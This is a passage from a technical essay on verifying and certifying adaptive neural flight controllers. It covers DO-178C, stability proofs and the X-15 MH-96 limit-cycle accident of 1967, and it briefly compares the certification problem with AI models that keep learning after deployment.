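# Verifying and certifying adaptive neural controllers, and what that experience suggests for AI models that keep learning

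## Adaptive controllers and what certification asks of them

An adaptive controller changes its own parameters during operation in response to measured errors. Most controllers, such as a car's cruise control or an airliner's autopilot, keep the parameters that engineers chose before the product shipped. Research aircraft have flown with adaptive controllers since the 1960s, including some with neural networks that learned during the flight. Regulators have been slow to approve them because the system that flies is not exactly the one that engineers tested on the ground.

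### One control loop and three ways to set its gain

Take an aircraft's pitch rate, the speed at which its nose rises or falls. The pilot pulls the stick, which sets a command *r* of, say, 5 degrees per second. A gyroscope, the sensor in this loop, measures the actual pitch rate *q*. The controller subtracts one from the other and moves the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail, by an angle

δ = *k* (*r* − *q*).

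The gain, *k*, sets how strongly the controller responds to a signal. The aircraft is the plant, the physical system under control. Engineers call the arrangement feedback because the elevator changes the pitch rate, which changes the next elevator command.

Choosing *k* takes some knowledge of the plant. Suppose the pitch rate obeys d*q*/d*t* = −*aq* + *b*δ, where *a* is the aircraft's natural damping and *b* is the effectiveness of the elevator. Putting the controller's equation into the plant's gives

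d*q*/d*t* = −(*a* + *bk*) *q* + *bkr*,

so the loop settles at a rate of *a* + *bk*. Elevator effectiveness rises with airspeed, since faster air pushes harder on the surface. A gain that gives a crisp response on approach to landing may therefore be several times too strong at high speed. On paper that only makes the loop quicker. In a real aircraft the actuator needs time to move the elevator and the fuselage bends, and these unmodeled dynamics (real behavior that the design equations leave out) delay each correction until it reinforces the error it should have removed. The stability margin is the amount of extra gain, phase lag or time delay that a loop tolerates before this happens.

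The simplest design uses a single fixed gain and accepts a compromise across all speeds. Gain scheduling does better. As *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) describes it, engineers design an ordinary controller and compute a set of gains for each of a finite number of flight conditions and aircraft configurations. The flight computer stores these sets and selects one according to variables such as airspeed and altitude. The gains change in flight, but they are all computed before takeoff. At any constant flight condition the controller is an ordinary fixed one, so engineers can test each set, in simulation and in flight, at the condition it was chosen for.

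True adaptation drops the table. The designer supplies a reference model, a mathematical description of the response that the controlled aircraft should have, and the controller computes the tracking error *e*, the difference between the actual response and the model's. An adaptation law then updates each parameter θ. A common form is

dθ/d*t* = −γφ*e*,

where φ is a signal such as the measured pitch rate and γ is the learning rate. If the nose lags behind the reference model while φ is positive, *e* is negative and θ grows until the lag disappears. This is a direct scheme, in the vocabulary of Nguyen (2018), in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*: the error adjusts the gain itself. An indirect scheme first estimates properties of the plant, such as *a* and *b*, and computes the gain from the estimates. Either way, nobody wrote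 down the resulting gains in advance.

### Why engineers want adaptation, and why they usually avoid it

A schedule works when designers can list the conditions in advance. Ten airspeeds and ten altitudes make a hundred table entries, which is manageable. Adding five degrees of failure for each of eight control surfaces brings the table to about 39 million entries, and it still has none for a missing wingtip. The computer would also have to determine which entry applied, and aircraft have no sensor for how much wing is missing, as they do for airspeed. Jacklin points out that damage, failed surfaces and aerodynamic upsets (departures from normal flight, such as a steep unintended roll) would require infinitely many sets of conditions. For such cases it is more practical to fix the controller's structure and let it adjust its own parameters.

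Good practice, though, is to use a fixed design wherever one performs acceptably. Engineers have had methods for computing the stability margin of a fixed loop for decades, but those methods assume that the loop stays the same during the analysis, and a controller that changes its gains as it runs breaks that assumption. An adaptive mechanism with enough authority to rescue a damaged aircraft also has enough, as Jacklin notes, to make a healthy one unflyable, and Nguyen judges incorrect learning to be worse than none. Because severe damage is rare, even a small chance of mislearning on an ordinary flight could outweigh the benefit of the occasional rescue.

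Jacklin found in 2008 that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had approved no adaptive flight controllers for commercial airspace except those that used gain scheduling. Nguyen reported the same ten years later.

### Verification, validation and certification

In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on large airplanes, verification means checking that a system meets its requirements, and validation means checking that those requirements are complete and correct. Jacklin instead uses "validation" for testing the finished code against its requirements, and both usages appear in the older literature. Certification is the regulator's finding that a design complies with the airworthiness rules.

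The work normally starts with a safety assessment, which identifies what could go wrong and how badly. Engineers use it to write the system requirements, then develop the software requirements, the design and the code. Testing starts with small units of code and proceeds to the integrated system, and each test traces to a requirement. Engineers are supposed to write the tests and their pass criteria before the code. Errors in the requirements are especially disruptive because they tend to surface only in late testing and send the project back to the start.

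The usual standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American body RTCA published in December 2011 and its European counterpart issued as ED-12C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as a means of compliance, though not the only one. The standard sets out objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and the evidence that shows they have been met. Rapita Systems, a vendor in the field, counts 71 objectives, 43 of them on verification.

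How many objectives apply depends on the software's level, which follows, as Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate '78*, explain, from the worst effect that anomalous behavior could have on the aircraft. Level A is the most critical and Level E carries no objectives at all. The levels differ, among other things, in how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. Consider a routine that sounds a warning if the landing gear is up and the altitude is low:

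- Level D requires no analysis of which code the tests exercised.
- Level C requires that the tests run every statement at least once.
- Level B requires also that every decision come out each way, so the warning must sound in one test and stay silent in another.
- Level A requires in addition that each condition independently change the outcome. One test has the gear up at low altitude, another changes only the gear, and another changes only the altitude.

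None of this determines whether the requirements describe a safe aircraft. *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, by Holloway, reconstructs the standard's implicit reasoning. If the requirements already include everything needed for safety, then software that meets them is safe, and the standard only has to cover correctness. The argument is sound, but it depends entirely on the requirements, which are the weak point for an adaptive controller. "Restore acceptable handling after damage" is a reasonable goal, but Jacklin complains that engineers often know such requirements only in outline and lack the metrics to make them testable.

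The rules on software changes also fit adaptive controllers badly. When a developer modifies previously approved software, the FAA calls for an analysis of what the change affects and what verification it needs. It also calls for safeguards against accidentally loading new software in flight. Both rules are written for changes made on the ground, where someone can examine them. An adaptation law changes the controller's parameters rather than its code, many times a second, and no one reviews the result before the aircraft uses it.

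### One in a billion

The rules for large airplanes require that any catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the airplane, be "extremely improbable". The FAA takes this to mean that nobody expects the condition to occur in the entire operational life of all airplanes of a type. Where engineers calculate the average probability, it must be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less.

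The figure comes from the British aviation regulator's work on Concorde. The regulator took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a target of one per ten million. It then assumed that an airplane has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target equally among them, giving each a limit of one per billion flight hours.

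A condition exactly at the limit would occur on average once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years. A fleet of a thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for thirty years, accumulates 90 million hours, so the chance of the condition ever occurring in that fleet is a little under one in ten. No test program can demonstrate such a rate directly, because 95 percent confidence would require about three billion hours without a failure, or a thousand years of that fleet's flying. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the measured failure rates of independent parts. They must also show that no single failure is catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

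That arithmetic works for pumps and sensors, which wear out at measurable rates. A design error has no such rate, because it is present in every copy and appears whenever the triggering conditions occur. The FAA applies its numbers only to hazards that are "statistically controllable" and handles design errors through development assurance, a disciplined process that includes DO-178C for software. It concedes that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, because nobody can determine all their states. A learning algorithm that goes wrong under an unforeseen sequence of gusts has a design error, which multiplying failure rates will not reveal.

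### What a test cannot sample

An adaptation law can be a few lines of arithmetic with no branches. A single test would then run every statement and achieve 100 percent statement coverage, but it would exercise only the few values that the learned parameters took during that test.

The central difficulty in certifying an adaptive controller is that its parameters change in flight. A fixed controller keeps the same parameters it was tested with, so each test only has to sample a flight condition. Testing an adaptive controller means sampling combinations of flight condition and parameter settings. The settings after an hour of flight depend on the gusts, stick movements and sensor noise during that hour, so two identical aircraft that take off with the same settings can land with different ones.

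Simulation can find faults, as Nguyen points out, but it can't prove that none remain. Jacklin describes the general practice of choosing test values for each parameter and running every combination. With five values each, three parameters need 125 runs (Jacklin prints 243, which is three to the fifth power rather than five to the third), ten need almost ten million, and twenty need about 95 trillion. Testing fewer combinations leaves most of the space unexplored. Mathematical proof is appealing because it can cover a whole range of settings at once, provided one is clear about what has been proved.

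### Four claims about learning

An engineer who calls a learning controller "stable" may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

The most modest guarantee is that errors stay bounded. Proofs of it generally rely on a Lyapunov function, a positive quantity, similar to energy, that keeps the errors bounded as long as it does not grow. It matters which errors the proof covers. Nguyen illustrates parameter drift, in which a learned parameter grows without limit even though the disturbance and the control signal stay bounded. A pilot watching the instruments would notice nothing wrong. A bound can also be too loose to be useful. For example, an aircraft's attitude error is bounded even if it can reach 40 degrees.

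Convergence is a stronger claim than boundedness. It means that the parameters settle at steady values, whereas bounded parameters can keep changing within their limits indefinitely. Parameters that settle can still be incorrect.

Whether the learned parameters converge to the right values is a separate question. Suppose a controller learns two numbers, θ₁ and θ₂, so that θ₁*x*₁ + θ₂*x*₂ gives the correct elevator command, and the true values are 2 and 1. In steady cruise, both signals, *x*₁ and *x*₂, equal 1. The correct output is 3, and any pair that adds up to 3 produces it, including 0 and 3. The tracking error is then zero, so the adaptation law stops changing the parameters, even if they are wrong. If the pilot then maneuvers so that *x*₁ becomes 2 and *x*₂ becomes 0, the correct output is 4, but a controller that has learned 0 and 3 outputs 0.

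The remedy is persistent excitation, which means inputs varied enough to drive the learned parameters to their correct values. Smooth flight does not provide it. Engineers can add a deliberate wobble to the controls. Jacklin observes that this worsens steady performance, but that without it an algorithm close to the right answer may start fitting its parameters to sensor noise and diverge. Another common fix is to switch learning off when the error is small, which is easy to try in simulation but hard to verify by analysis. Correct values matter even if the aircraft has followed its reference model so far, because the next maneuver may use the parameters in a combination that the earlier flying never tested.

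The last issue is how fast the controller learns. If damage leaves an aircraft with a pitch error that doubles every second, a controller that needs ten seconds to learn the new dynamics lets the error grow a thousandfold. The usual Lyapunov proof shows that the errors stay bounded, but not how long learning will take. Raising the learning rate γ can speed up adaptation, but Jacklin reports that fast adaptation in the presence of noise and unmodeled dynamics produces instability, and Nguyen shows that the tolerance for time delay shrinks as the learning rate rises. According to Nguyen, as of 2018 no analytical or formal method could verify that parameters converge to the correct solution within a given time. Jacklin had called that demonstration the crux of any acceptable certification plan.

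The same questions arise for AI models whose weights change in use. Most deployed AI models are frozen models, whose parameters the developer fixes before release, so a pre-release evaluation at least tests the weights that people will use. Deployment-time learning, meaning any change to a model's parameters while it is in use, removes that assurance, whatever the architecture. How much of aviation's experience transfers is an open question. A flight controller has a reference model, so it can compute its own error many times a second. Nobody has an equation for the response that a model should give when it drafts a contract or offers medical advice, so it is unclear what error an adaptation law would reduce or a proof would bound.

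## The X-15's self-adjusting gains and the 1967 accident

The X-15 was a single-seat rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968 to study hypersonic flight. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet. On high flights the rocket pushed it into a steep climb, and the pilot coasted out of most of the atmosphere before gliding back to land. Two of the three aircraft had ordinary dampers with fixed gains. The third, the X-15-3, flew 65 times with an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96. On the last of those flights, on 15 November 1967, the aircraft broke up and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls this the only flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller.

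Gain scheduling was difficult on the X-15. Dynamic pressure, which measures how hard the oncoming air pushes and therefore affects how much force a control surface can produce, ranged from almost nothing to 1,889 pounds per square foot, according to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971). A schedule also needs reliable measurements of the flight condition, and pilots used the conventional airspeed and altitude instruments only below Mach 2 and 80,000 feet. The MH-96 set its gains without air data by searching for the highest gain that the control loop would tolerate at that moment.

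### Finding the highest usable gain

When the gain is very high, an aircraft's response to a command hardly depends on the aircraft's own characteristics. In the pitch-rate equation given earlier, the aircraft settles at a fraction *bk*/(*a* + *bk*) of the commanded rate. If *a* is 1 and *bk* is 9, that fraction is 90 percent, and halving the elevator's effectiveness *b* lowers it to 82 percent. If *bk* is 99, halving *b* lowers it only from 99 percent to 98 percent.

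The MH-96 applied this idea to pitch and roll. Moving the stick sent an electrical signal to a reference model, which produced a smooth response with a time constant of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The controller multiplied the tracking error by a variable gain and moved the tail surfaces to reduce the error. The designers wanted the loop to have three to five times the model's bandwidth so that the aircraft would follow the model closely.

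Unmodeled dynamics limit how high the gain can go. At what NASA calls the critical gain, the loop starts to oscillate on the verge of instability. This value falls as the air thickens and the tail becomes more effective, so a circuit called the gain changer had to keep tracking it:

1. A band-pass filter took the controller's output and kept only the part near the frequency at which instability would appear.
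2. The circuit converted that filtered signal into an amplitude and compared it with a set point.
3. If the amplitude exceeded the set point, the circuit lowered the gain. Otherwise it raised the gain.
4. Fixed upper and lower limits kept the gain within a set range.

Dydek (2007), in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, a master's thesis at MIT, reconstructed the rule in equations. Put simply, if *F* is the filtered signal, *s* the set point and *c* a positive constant, then the gain changes at the rate

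d*k*/d*t* = −*c* (|*F*| − *s*).

Dydek also limited how fast the gain could change, letting it fall quickly but rise only slowly. A gain that is too high can destroy the aircraft within seconds, while one that is too low usually just makes it sluggish.

The small oscillation that the gain changer regulated is an example of a limit cycle, an oscillation that sustains itself and settles at a steady amplitude. The MH-96 used it as a gauge of how close the loop was to instability. (NASA's Space Launch System rocket has a related form of gain adjustment.)

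NASA places the frequency of this oscillation above the aircraft's natural frequency and below the lowest frequency at which the structure would vibrate. Dydek centered his filter at 0.5 hertz, which looks low. Three to five times the bandwidth of the pitch model is roughly 1 to 1.6 hertz, and a loop usually becomes unstable near or above the top of its bandwidth. The reconstruction may therefore have monitored a different part of the signal than the real circuit did.

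Structural vibration also restricted the gain range. Before the MH-96 flew, the simpler damper on another X-15 had made the horizontal tail vibrate at its structural frequency. The MH-96 had much higher gains, so its engineers added a deep notch filter, which removes a narrow band of frequencies. But the filter delayed the signal, and that delay also caused limit cycles. The engineers had to lower both the maximum and the minimum gain to reach an acceptable compromise.

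### What the pilots liked

Pilots rated the X-15-3 well, but its advantage over the fixed-gain aircraft was narrower than its reputation suggests. NASA found a substantial difference only at low dynamic pressure, chiefly when the aircraft was outside the atmosphere or re-entering it. The MH-96 held the damping ratio, a measure of how quickly an oscillation dies away, at about 0.5. The fixed-gain system let the ratio vary, but it stayed above 0.3 at reasonable dynamic pressures, and pilots could not feel the difference.

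The high gain proved useful during re-entry, when it damped out most of the aircraft's wobbling while the air was still thin. In the fixed-gain aircraft, the wobble often lasted until the deceleration built up. Its frequency then changed so quickly that a pilot who tried to damp it by hand could easily make it worse.

Adaptation was only part of what the pilots were rating. In NASA's report, a pilot attributes the good handling outside the atmosphere to automatic attitude hold, a stick that commanded a rate of rotation, and a well-designed side controller, none of which requires an adaptive gain. The control system also reduced the pilot's workload during re-entry by blending the tail surfaces with the reaction controls, the small rockets that turn the aircraft where the air is too thin for a tail to work.

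There is better evidence that the MH-96 coped with changes to the aircraft. In a ground simulator, engineers varied the aircraft's stability until a pilot could not fly it unaided, and the MH-96 still gave acceptable handling when it operated near the critical gain. They also coated one side of the horizontal tail with half an inch of heat-resistant material, which had no effect on handling in flight. Each axis had two electronic channels, and when one failed, the other raised its gain to compensate. Over the 65 flights, NASA counted two lasting failures that affected performance, and the pilot noticed one of them. Maintenance technicians found eight more that no pilot had detected.

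### How the gain could go wrong

The gain changer was based on a plausible rule that oscillation at the chosen frequency means the gain is too high, and no oscillation means the gain can be raised. No one had proved that a loop governed by this rule would remain stable, and in flight both parts of the rule were sometimes wrong.

Turbulence, electrical noise, structural vibration and rapid stick movements could all produce a signal at the monitored frequency and lower the gain unnecessarily. In early simulator tests, a sharp stick movement at high altitude cut the gain so far that the reaction controls switched off. Engineers fixed this by filtering out most of the pilot's slower inputs before they reached the gain changer. But they could not remove every false signal, and on one flight electrical noise degraded the system so badly that the pilot switched to the manual reaction controls.

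The opposite error, leaving the gain too high, was more dangerous. In near-vacuum the tail had almost no effect, so the loop did not oscillate and the gain rose to its maximum. On the way back down, the tail regained its effectiveness and the gain should have dropped. But slack in the mechanical linkage absorbed small movements, so the oscillation didn't appear and the gain stayed high for too long, a condition NASA calls supercritical gain.

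Saturation could also hide the oscillation. Suppose an amplifier can put out at most 10 volts, and a 1-volt oscillation is added to a steady 5-volt signal. The output swings between 4 and 6 volts, and the filter detects the oscillation. If a large stick command raises the steady signal to 15 volts, the output should swing between 14 and 16, but the amplifier puts out a constant 10. The filter then detects no oscillation and the circuit raises the gain, even though the aircraft may already be shaking. NASA blamed this masking for incidents in which the gain rose past its critical value and the loop became unstable.

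The X-15's actuators could move its tail surfaces at no more than 26 degrees per second. If the controller commands a swing of 10 degrees each way once a second, the surface would have to move at up to 63 degrees per second to keep up. Instead it moves back and forth at its top speed, travels only 6.5 degrees each way, and reverses about 0.14 seconds after the command does. This delay strengthens the oscillation, but the speed limit also stops it from growing forever, and the result is a large limit cycle.

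A modest cut in gain may not end the oscillation. The surface travels only 6.5 degrees each way whether the command swings by 20 degrees or 10, so halving the gain to bring the command from 20 degrees down to 10 doesn't reduce the surface's motion. The gain has to fall a long way before the actuator can follow its commands again.

Another weakness of the X-15 was that the same two horizontal surfaces controlled both pitch and roll. On two flights, pitch control used all of the surfaces' available movement, and the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. One of these incidents began with a modest pitch command while the gain was at its maximum. NASA also faulted the installation because engineers had added the MH-96 to an existing mechanical system, through which a pilot could make commands larger than the electronics could handle.

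### The flight of 15 November 1967

Barshi, Statler and Orr give a timed account of the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. The B-52 released the aircraft at 10:30:07. A minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experimental probe in the right wingtip pod began to arc. Electrical noise spread through the aircraft's systems and continued until 10:33:53. This was the probe's first high-altitude flight, and management had not required environmental testing of such equipment.

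At 10:31:28 Adams reported warning lights for the flight-data computer and the instruments. Six seconds later he switched his main attitude indicator to a precision mode that pilots used only occasionally, and began taking several readings from the system that had just shown a fault. During a planned wing-rocking maneuver he banked past the specified angles, and the nose began drifting slowly to the right. At 10:32:28 he reported that he had lost the pitch and roll dampers, and the flight controller told him he was "looking real good".

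The aircraft passed the top of its arc at about 10:32:51. Adams was then working on a precise attitude-tracking task, and at 10:33:05 he took direct control of the reaction jets with the left-hand stick. He did not correct the heading error. The evidence suggests he responded to the attitude indicator as if it were still in its normal mode. At 10:33:39 he said that the aircraft seemed "squirrelly", and at 10:34:01 that he was in a spin. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet and nearly Mach 5.

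The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, at 10:34:30, upside down and in a 45-degree dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 entered a limit cycle and drove the control surfaces back and forth across their full travel at 26 degrees per second. The aircraft was falling into thicker air, where the same tail movements produced larger forces. It began to break up at 10:34:54, seventeen seconds after the oscillation started.

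### Two explanations

In the 2008 conference paper *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky treat the accident mainly as a failure of the adaptive controller. Their simulation combined a model of the aircraft, their reconstruction of the MH-96, and an automatic controller that followed a planned speed and altitude in place of the pilot. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80 percent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, starting at 80 seconds.

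The simulation then reproduced much of the accident. The heading drifted and hovered around 15 degrees, the aircraft left its planned path near the peak, it entered a spin, and the MH-96 went into a limit cycle. Unlike in the reported accident, the wing-rocking maneuver was not excessive, and the aircraft never recovered from its spin. Dydek and his colleagues attribute the missing recovery to piloting techniques that their controller could not reproduce.

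In later NASA work that considers the whole system, Barshi and colleagues agree that the electrical disturbance started the sequence, and they attribute the breakup to the structural loads from the MH-96's limit cycle. But they don't explain the heading drift by the lopsided loss of control, as the simulation does. In their account, Adams was maneuvering with reaction jets that worked only intermittently, may have been too busy to notice the yaw, and then probably misread a display. They also list several ways the flight might have ended safely with the same controller. Ground control could have aborted the flight when the malfunctions appeared, or Adams could have disengaged the MH-96 when he took manual control, as he was supposed to. They think disengaging it would probably have prevented the limit cycle.

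The original accident board speculated that Adams was prone to spatial disorientation. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected him during the boost or the experimental maneuvers. They emphasize his very heavy workload instead.

The NASA explanation fits the timing better. The electrical noise stopped eight seconds before Adams reported the spin and 44 seconds before the limit cycle began, whereas the simulated fault stayed in place. Recovery from a Mach 5 spin is also hard to reconcile with a tail surface that had permanently lost most of its effect. Barshi and colleagues also present telemetry that includes the MH-96's gains, while the 2008 paper states that recorded data from the flight were unavailable.

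### Would a modern adaptive controller have saved the aircraft?

Dydek and colleagues replaced the simulated MH-96 with their own controller and repeated the fault. This controller combined gains computed in advance for ten flight conditions with an adaptation law derived from a Lyapunov-based stability proof. It completed the maneuver almost as well as it had without the fault. They concluded that with such a controller all 200 or so X-15 flights would have ended safely, "without a single exception".

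One simulated fault on one trajectory cannot support that claim. Nearly all of those flights ended safely with the old controllers, and the paper doesn't test whether the new one would have handled them equally well. The ten flight conditions all came from the simulated trajectory, not from the X-15's full range of speeds and altitudes.

The model also leaves out several things that mattered in 1967. It limits how far the tail surfaces can move, but the paper lists no limit on how fast they can move, and NASA's explanation of the limit cycle depends on such a limit. It treats the airframe as rigid, so the structural vibration that had forced engineers to lower the MH-96's gains cannot occur in the model. It also omits sensor dynamics, which favors the new controller because that controller needed measurements of angle of attack and sideslip (the angles at which the air meets the aircraft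 vertically and from the side). The X-15's readings of both were unreliable at high altitude, and on the accident flight Adams was getting them from a system with its malfunction light on.

Even within the simulation, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from adaptation. The new controller also had more measurements, better coordination between the axes and a carefully designed fixed part, any of which might have helped. It spent significant periods at or near the limits of the control surfaces, with the damaged one restricted to the equivalent of 6 degrees each way. During those periods, the surfaces would have had little movement left to respond to a gust or an abrupt command.

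The simulation supports only the claim that a controller designed for actuator saturation and loss of effectiveness can withstand a severe fault that causes a reconstruction of the MH-96 to fail. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) cautiously describes how the controller and the aircraft "might have led to" the crash. Its adaptive design accounts for limits on how far the actuators can move, but not on how fast.

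For a linear model of the aircraft, the stability proof covers any partial loss of effectiveness in a control surface, at any learning rate. Dydek's thesis tests the controller on the full nonlinear model at 60,000 feet and Mach 2.6, increasing the loss until the simulation fails. The adaptive controller tolerated far more damage than its fixed part did alone, but the guarantee did not hold for this model.

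## A stability proof for an adaptive controller, step by step

The stability guarantee for the redesigned X-15 controller comes from a Lyapunov argument. Jacklin worried that most engineers find such proofs hard to follow, and that certifying officials may therefore give them little weight. But the simplest one needs only basic calculus, and it has the same limits as the proofs for full aircraft.

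### One unknown number and one adjustable gain

Take a plant with a single state *x*, such as pitch rate, that obeys

d*x*/d*t* = *ax* + *u*,

where *u* is the controller's command and *a* is a constant that the designer does not know. (In the earlier pitch-rate equation *a* stood for damping. Here a positive *a* means that a disturbance grows on its own.) The reference model is

d*x*ₘ/d*t* = −2*x*ₘ + 2*r*,

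so *x*ₘ moves smoothly to the pilot's command *r* with a time constant of half a second.

The controller applies *u* = −*kx* + 2*r*, where *k* is the adjustable gain. Putting this into the plant's equation gives d*x*/d*t* = (*a* − *k*)*x* + 2*r*, which matches the reference model exactly if *k* equals the ideal gain, *k*∗ = *a* + 2. If *a* is 1, the ideal gain is 3. Since the designer doesn't know *a*, the controller has to find the gain from the tracking error *e* = *x* − *x*ₘ, using the adaptation law

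d*k*/d*t* = γ*ex*.

The sign is opposite to the one in the earlier general law because *k* enters the command with a minus sign, so raising *k* pulls a positive *x* down harder.

The adaptation law comes from the stability proof. In the late 1950s, engineers used the "MIT rule", which moves each gain in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, recount that this rule could cause instability, especially when the adjustment lagged behind the error. In the 1960s, several researchers turned to Lyapunov's method, in which the designer first writes down the Lyapunov function and then picks an adaptation law that keeps the function from growing.

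### The proof

Let *g* = *k* − *k*∗ be the gain error. The ideal gain is constant, so *g* changes at the same rate as *k*, namely γ*ex*. Subtracting the model's equation from the plant's, and using *a* − *k* = −2 − *g*, gives

d*e*/d*t* = −2*e* − *gx*.

The first term always shrinks the tracking error. The second comes from having the wrong gain and can push the error either way. Now define

*V* = *e*²/2 + *g*²/(2γ).

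This quantity is never negative, and it is zero only if the tracking error and the gain error are both zero. Its rate of change is

d*V*/d*t* = *e*(−2*e* − *gx*) + (*g*/γ)(γ*ex*) = −2*e*².

The proof depends on the cancellation in that line. The harmful term, −*egx*, has an unknown sign because *g* is unknown, but the adaptation law contributes exactly +*egx*, whatever the value of *a*.

*V* never grows, so its starting value limits how large *e* and *g* can get. A bounded command keeps *x*ₘ bounded, and because *e* is bounded too, so is *x*.

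Showing that the tracking error goes to zero takes one more step. The rate −2*e*² is zero whenever *e* is zero, even if the gain is wrong, so *V* might level off at any value. But *V* cannot fall below zero, so the integral of *e*² over all future time is at most half the starting value of *V*. Every term in the equation for d*e*/d*t* is also bounded, which limits how fast the error can change. This limit rules out occasional, ever-narrower spikes, which a finite integral alone would allow, so the error must go to zero. This step is called Barbalat's lemma. *On Adaptive Control with Closed-loop Reference Models* (Gibson, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2013) uses it in a version of the proof with two adjustable gains and an unknown control effectiveness.

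### Why fast adaptation looks attractive

Suppose that *a* = 1, so the ideal gain is 3, and that the controller starts with *k* = 0 and no tracking error. The starting value of *V* is 9/(2γ). Since *e*²/2 can never exceed *V*,

|*e*| ≤ 3/√γ.

The error never exceeds 3 with γ = 1, about 0.95 with γ = 10, or 0.3 with γ = 100. These bounds hold for every command the pilot might give, even though the plant is unstable at the start. Gibson and colleagues show that, in general, the squared error never exceeds its initial value plus 1/γ times the squared initial gain error.

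Raising the learning rate γ can apparently make the peak error as small as a designer wants, but beyond γ = 1 it also makes the errors oscillate faster and does not shorten the settling time. When the command is held at 1 and *x* is close to 1, the equations are approximately d*e*/d*t* = −2*e* − *g* and d*g*/d*t* = γ*e*. With γ = 1, their solutions settle without oscillating. With γ = 10 they oscillate about once every two seconds, and with γ = 100 about 1.6 times a second, yet they die away no sooner than with γ = 1. Gibson and colleagues describe oscillation that worsens with the learning rate as a universal observation in adaptive control. On a real aircraft, unmodeled dynamics amplify quick oscillations.

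### Learning stops when the error does

The adaptation law multiplies *e* by *x*, so the gain stops changing when either one reaches zero. When the command is zero, the equations have an exact solution that shows a possible consequence.

Let *a* = 1, γ = 1 and *k* = 0, and suppose a gust knocks *x* from 0 to 0.1. The plant is unstable, so *x* grows, and *k* grows with it. After three seconds *x* peaks at about 1.0, ten times the original disturbance, just as *k* passes 1 and the loop becomes stable. Then *x* decays to zero and *k* settles at 2.005, although the ideal gain is 3. Initial displacements of 1 and 3 would lead to final gains of 2.41 and 4.16. In general the final gain is 1 + √(1 + γ*x*₀²), where *x*₀ is the initial displacement, so it equals the ideal gain of 3 only if *x*₀ is √(3/γ).

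All of this is consistent with the proof, since the tracking error did go to zero. But when the pilot next commands a pitch rate of 1, a controller with a gain of 2.005 starts driving the aircraft toward a rate of almost 2, and the gain improves only after that error has appeared.

Persistent excitation rules out this kind of false rest. *Convergence Properties of Adaptive Systems and the Definition of Exponential Stability* (Jenkins, Annaswamy and colleagues, 2015) gives the usual definition, which for a single gain requires some window length *T* and positive number α such that the integral of *x*² over every window of length *T* is at least α. The signal can pass through zero as long as it doesn't fade away. In the one-gain example, a steady, nonzero command is enough.

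With several parameters, the same must hold for every weighted combination of the signals, with the weights scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The earlier cruise example fails this test because *x*₁ − *x*₂ is always zero. If the signals were sin *t* and cos *t*, every such combination would be a wave of the same height, and the parameters would converge.

A good controller works against this condition because it holds the aircraft steady. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace the problem to the Soviet engineer Feldbaum, who argued in 1960 that a controller of an uncertain system must both steer the system and probe it. The controller needs enough probing to learn about the system, but too much makes its control worse. Machine learning researchers call this the exploration-exploitation tradeoff.

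Designers usually try to secure excitation through the command, because they choose that signal. Jenkins and colleagues prove that the command alone does not guarantee excitation, since *x* also depends on the learned gain. A gain that is far too strong holds *x* near zero, which leaves the adaptation law with almost no excitation. In their example, a steady command should bring *x* to 3. They started the gain too strong by 2, 4 and 8, which held *x* at 1, 0.6 and 0.33. The errors took 5.37, 5.62 and 8.19 time units, respectively, to shrink to 5 percent of their starting size.

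Some newer methods relax the condition by storing data. The method in *Data-Driven Robust Model Reference Adaptive Control with Parameter Convergence* (2026) needs only one sufficiently varied stretch of recorded data, although disturbances in the recording leave a lasting mismatch. This would help an aircraft whose dynamics stay the same. But after damage, the stored data no longer describe the aircraft, so the controller needs another varied stretch of flying.

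### No useful deadline

The proof does limit the total amount of error. With γ = 1, the integral of *e*² is at most 2.25, so the tracking error can exceed 0.1 for no more than 225 seconds in total. But those seconds could come at any time. If the command is zero and nothing disturbs the unstable plant, *x* and *k* stay at zero, and learning begins only when a gust arrives. A weaker gust takes longer to correct. The displacement of 0.1 peaked after three seconds, while one of 0.001 takes 7.6 seconds to peak and still reaches about 1.

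With persistent excitation, if the designer can limit how wrong the starting values are, there is a time by which the errors will have shrunk to any chosen size. Jenkins and colleagues warn against claiming more, because there is an unbounded region in which the errors cannot move faster than a fixed speed, so the time to halve them grows at least in proportion to their size. Many authors had wrongly written that adaptive systems converge exponentially from any starting point, which would mean that halving a large error takes no longer than halving a small one. To promise that the errors will be small enough by a given time, an applicant for certification would have to state how wrong the gains could be after the worst damage and how varied the flying would be afterward, neither of which is easy to know in advance.

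### From one gain to a neural network

A gain multiplied by *x* can cancel only an effect that is proportional to *x*. Aerodynamic forces are often more complicated, so suppose that the plant obeys d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *u*, where *f* is an unknown function. A simple neural network estimates it with basis functions φᵢ(*x*), for example bell-shaped bumps centered at different pitch rates. The network multiplies each bump by an adjustable weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the results. The controller subtracts that sum from its command,

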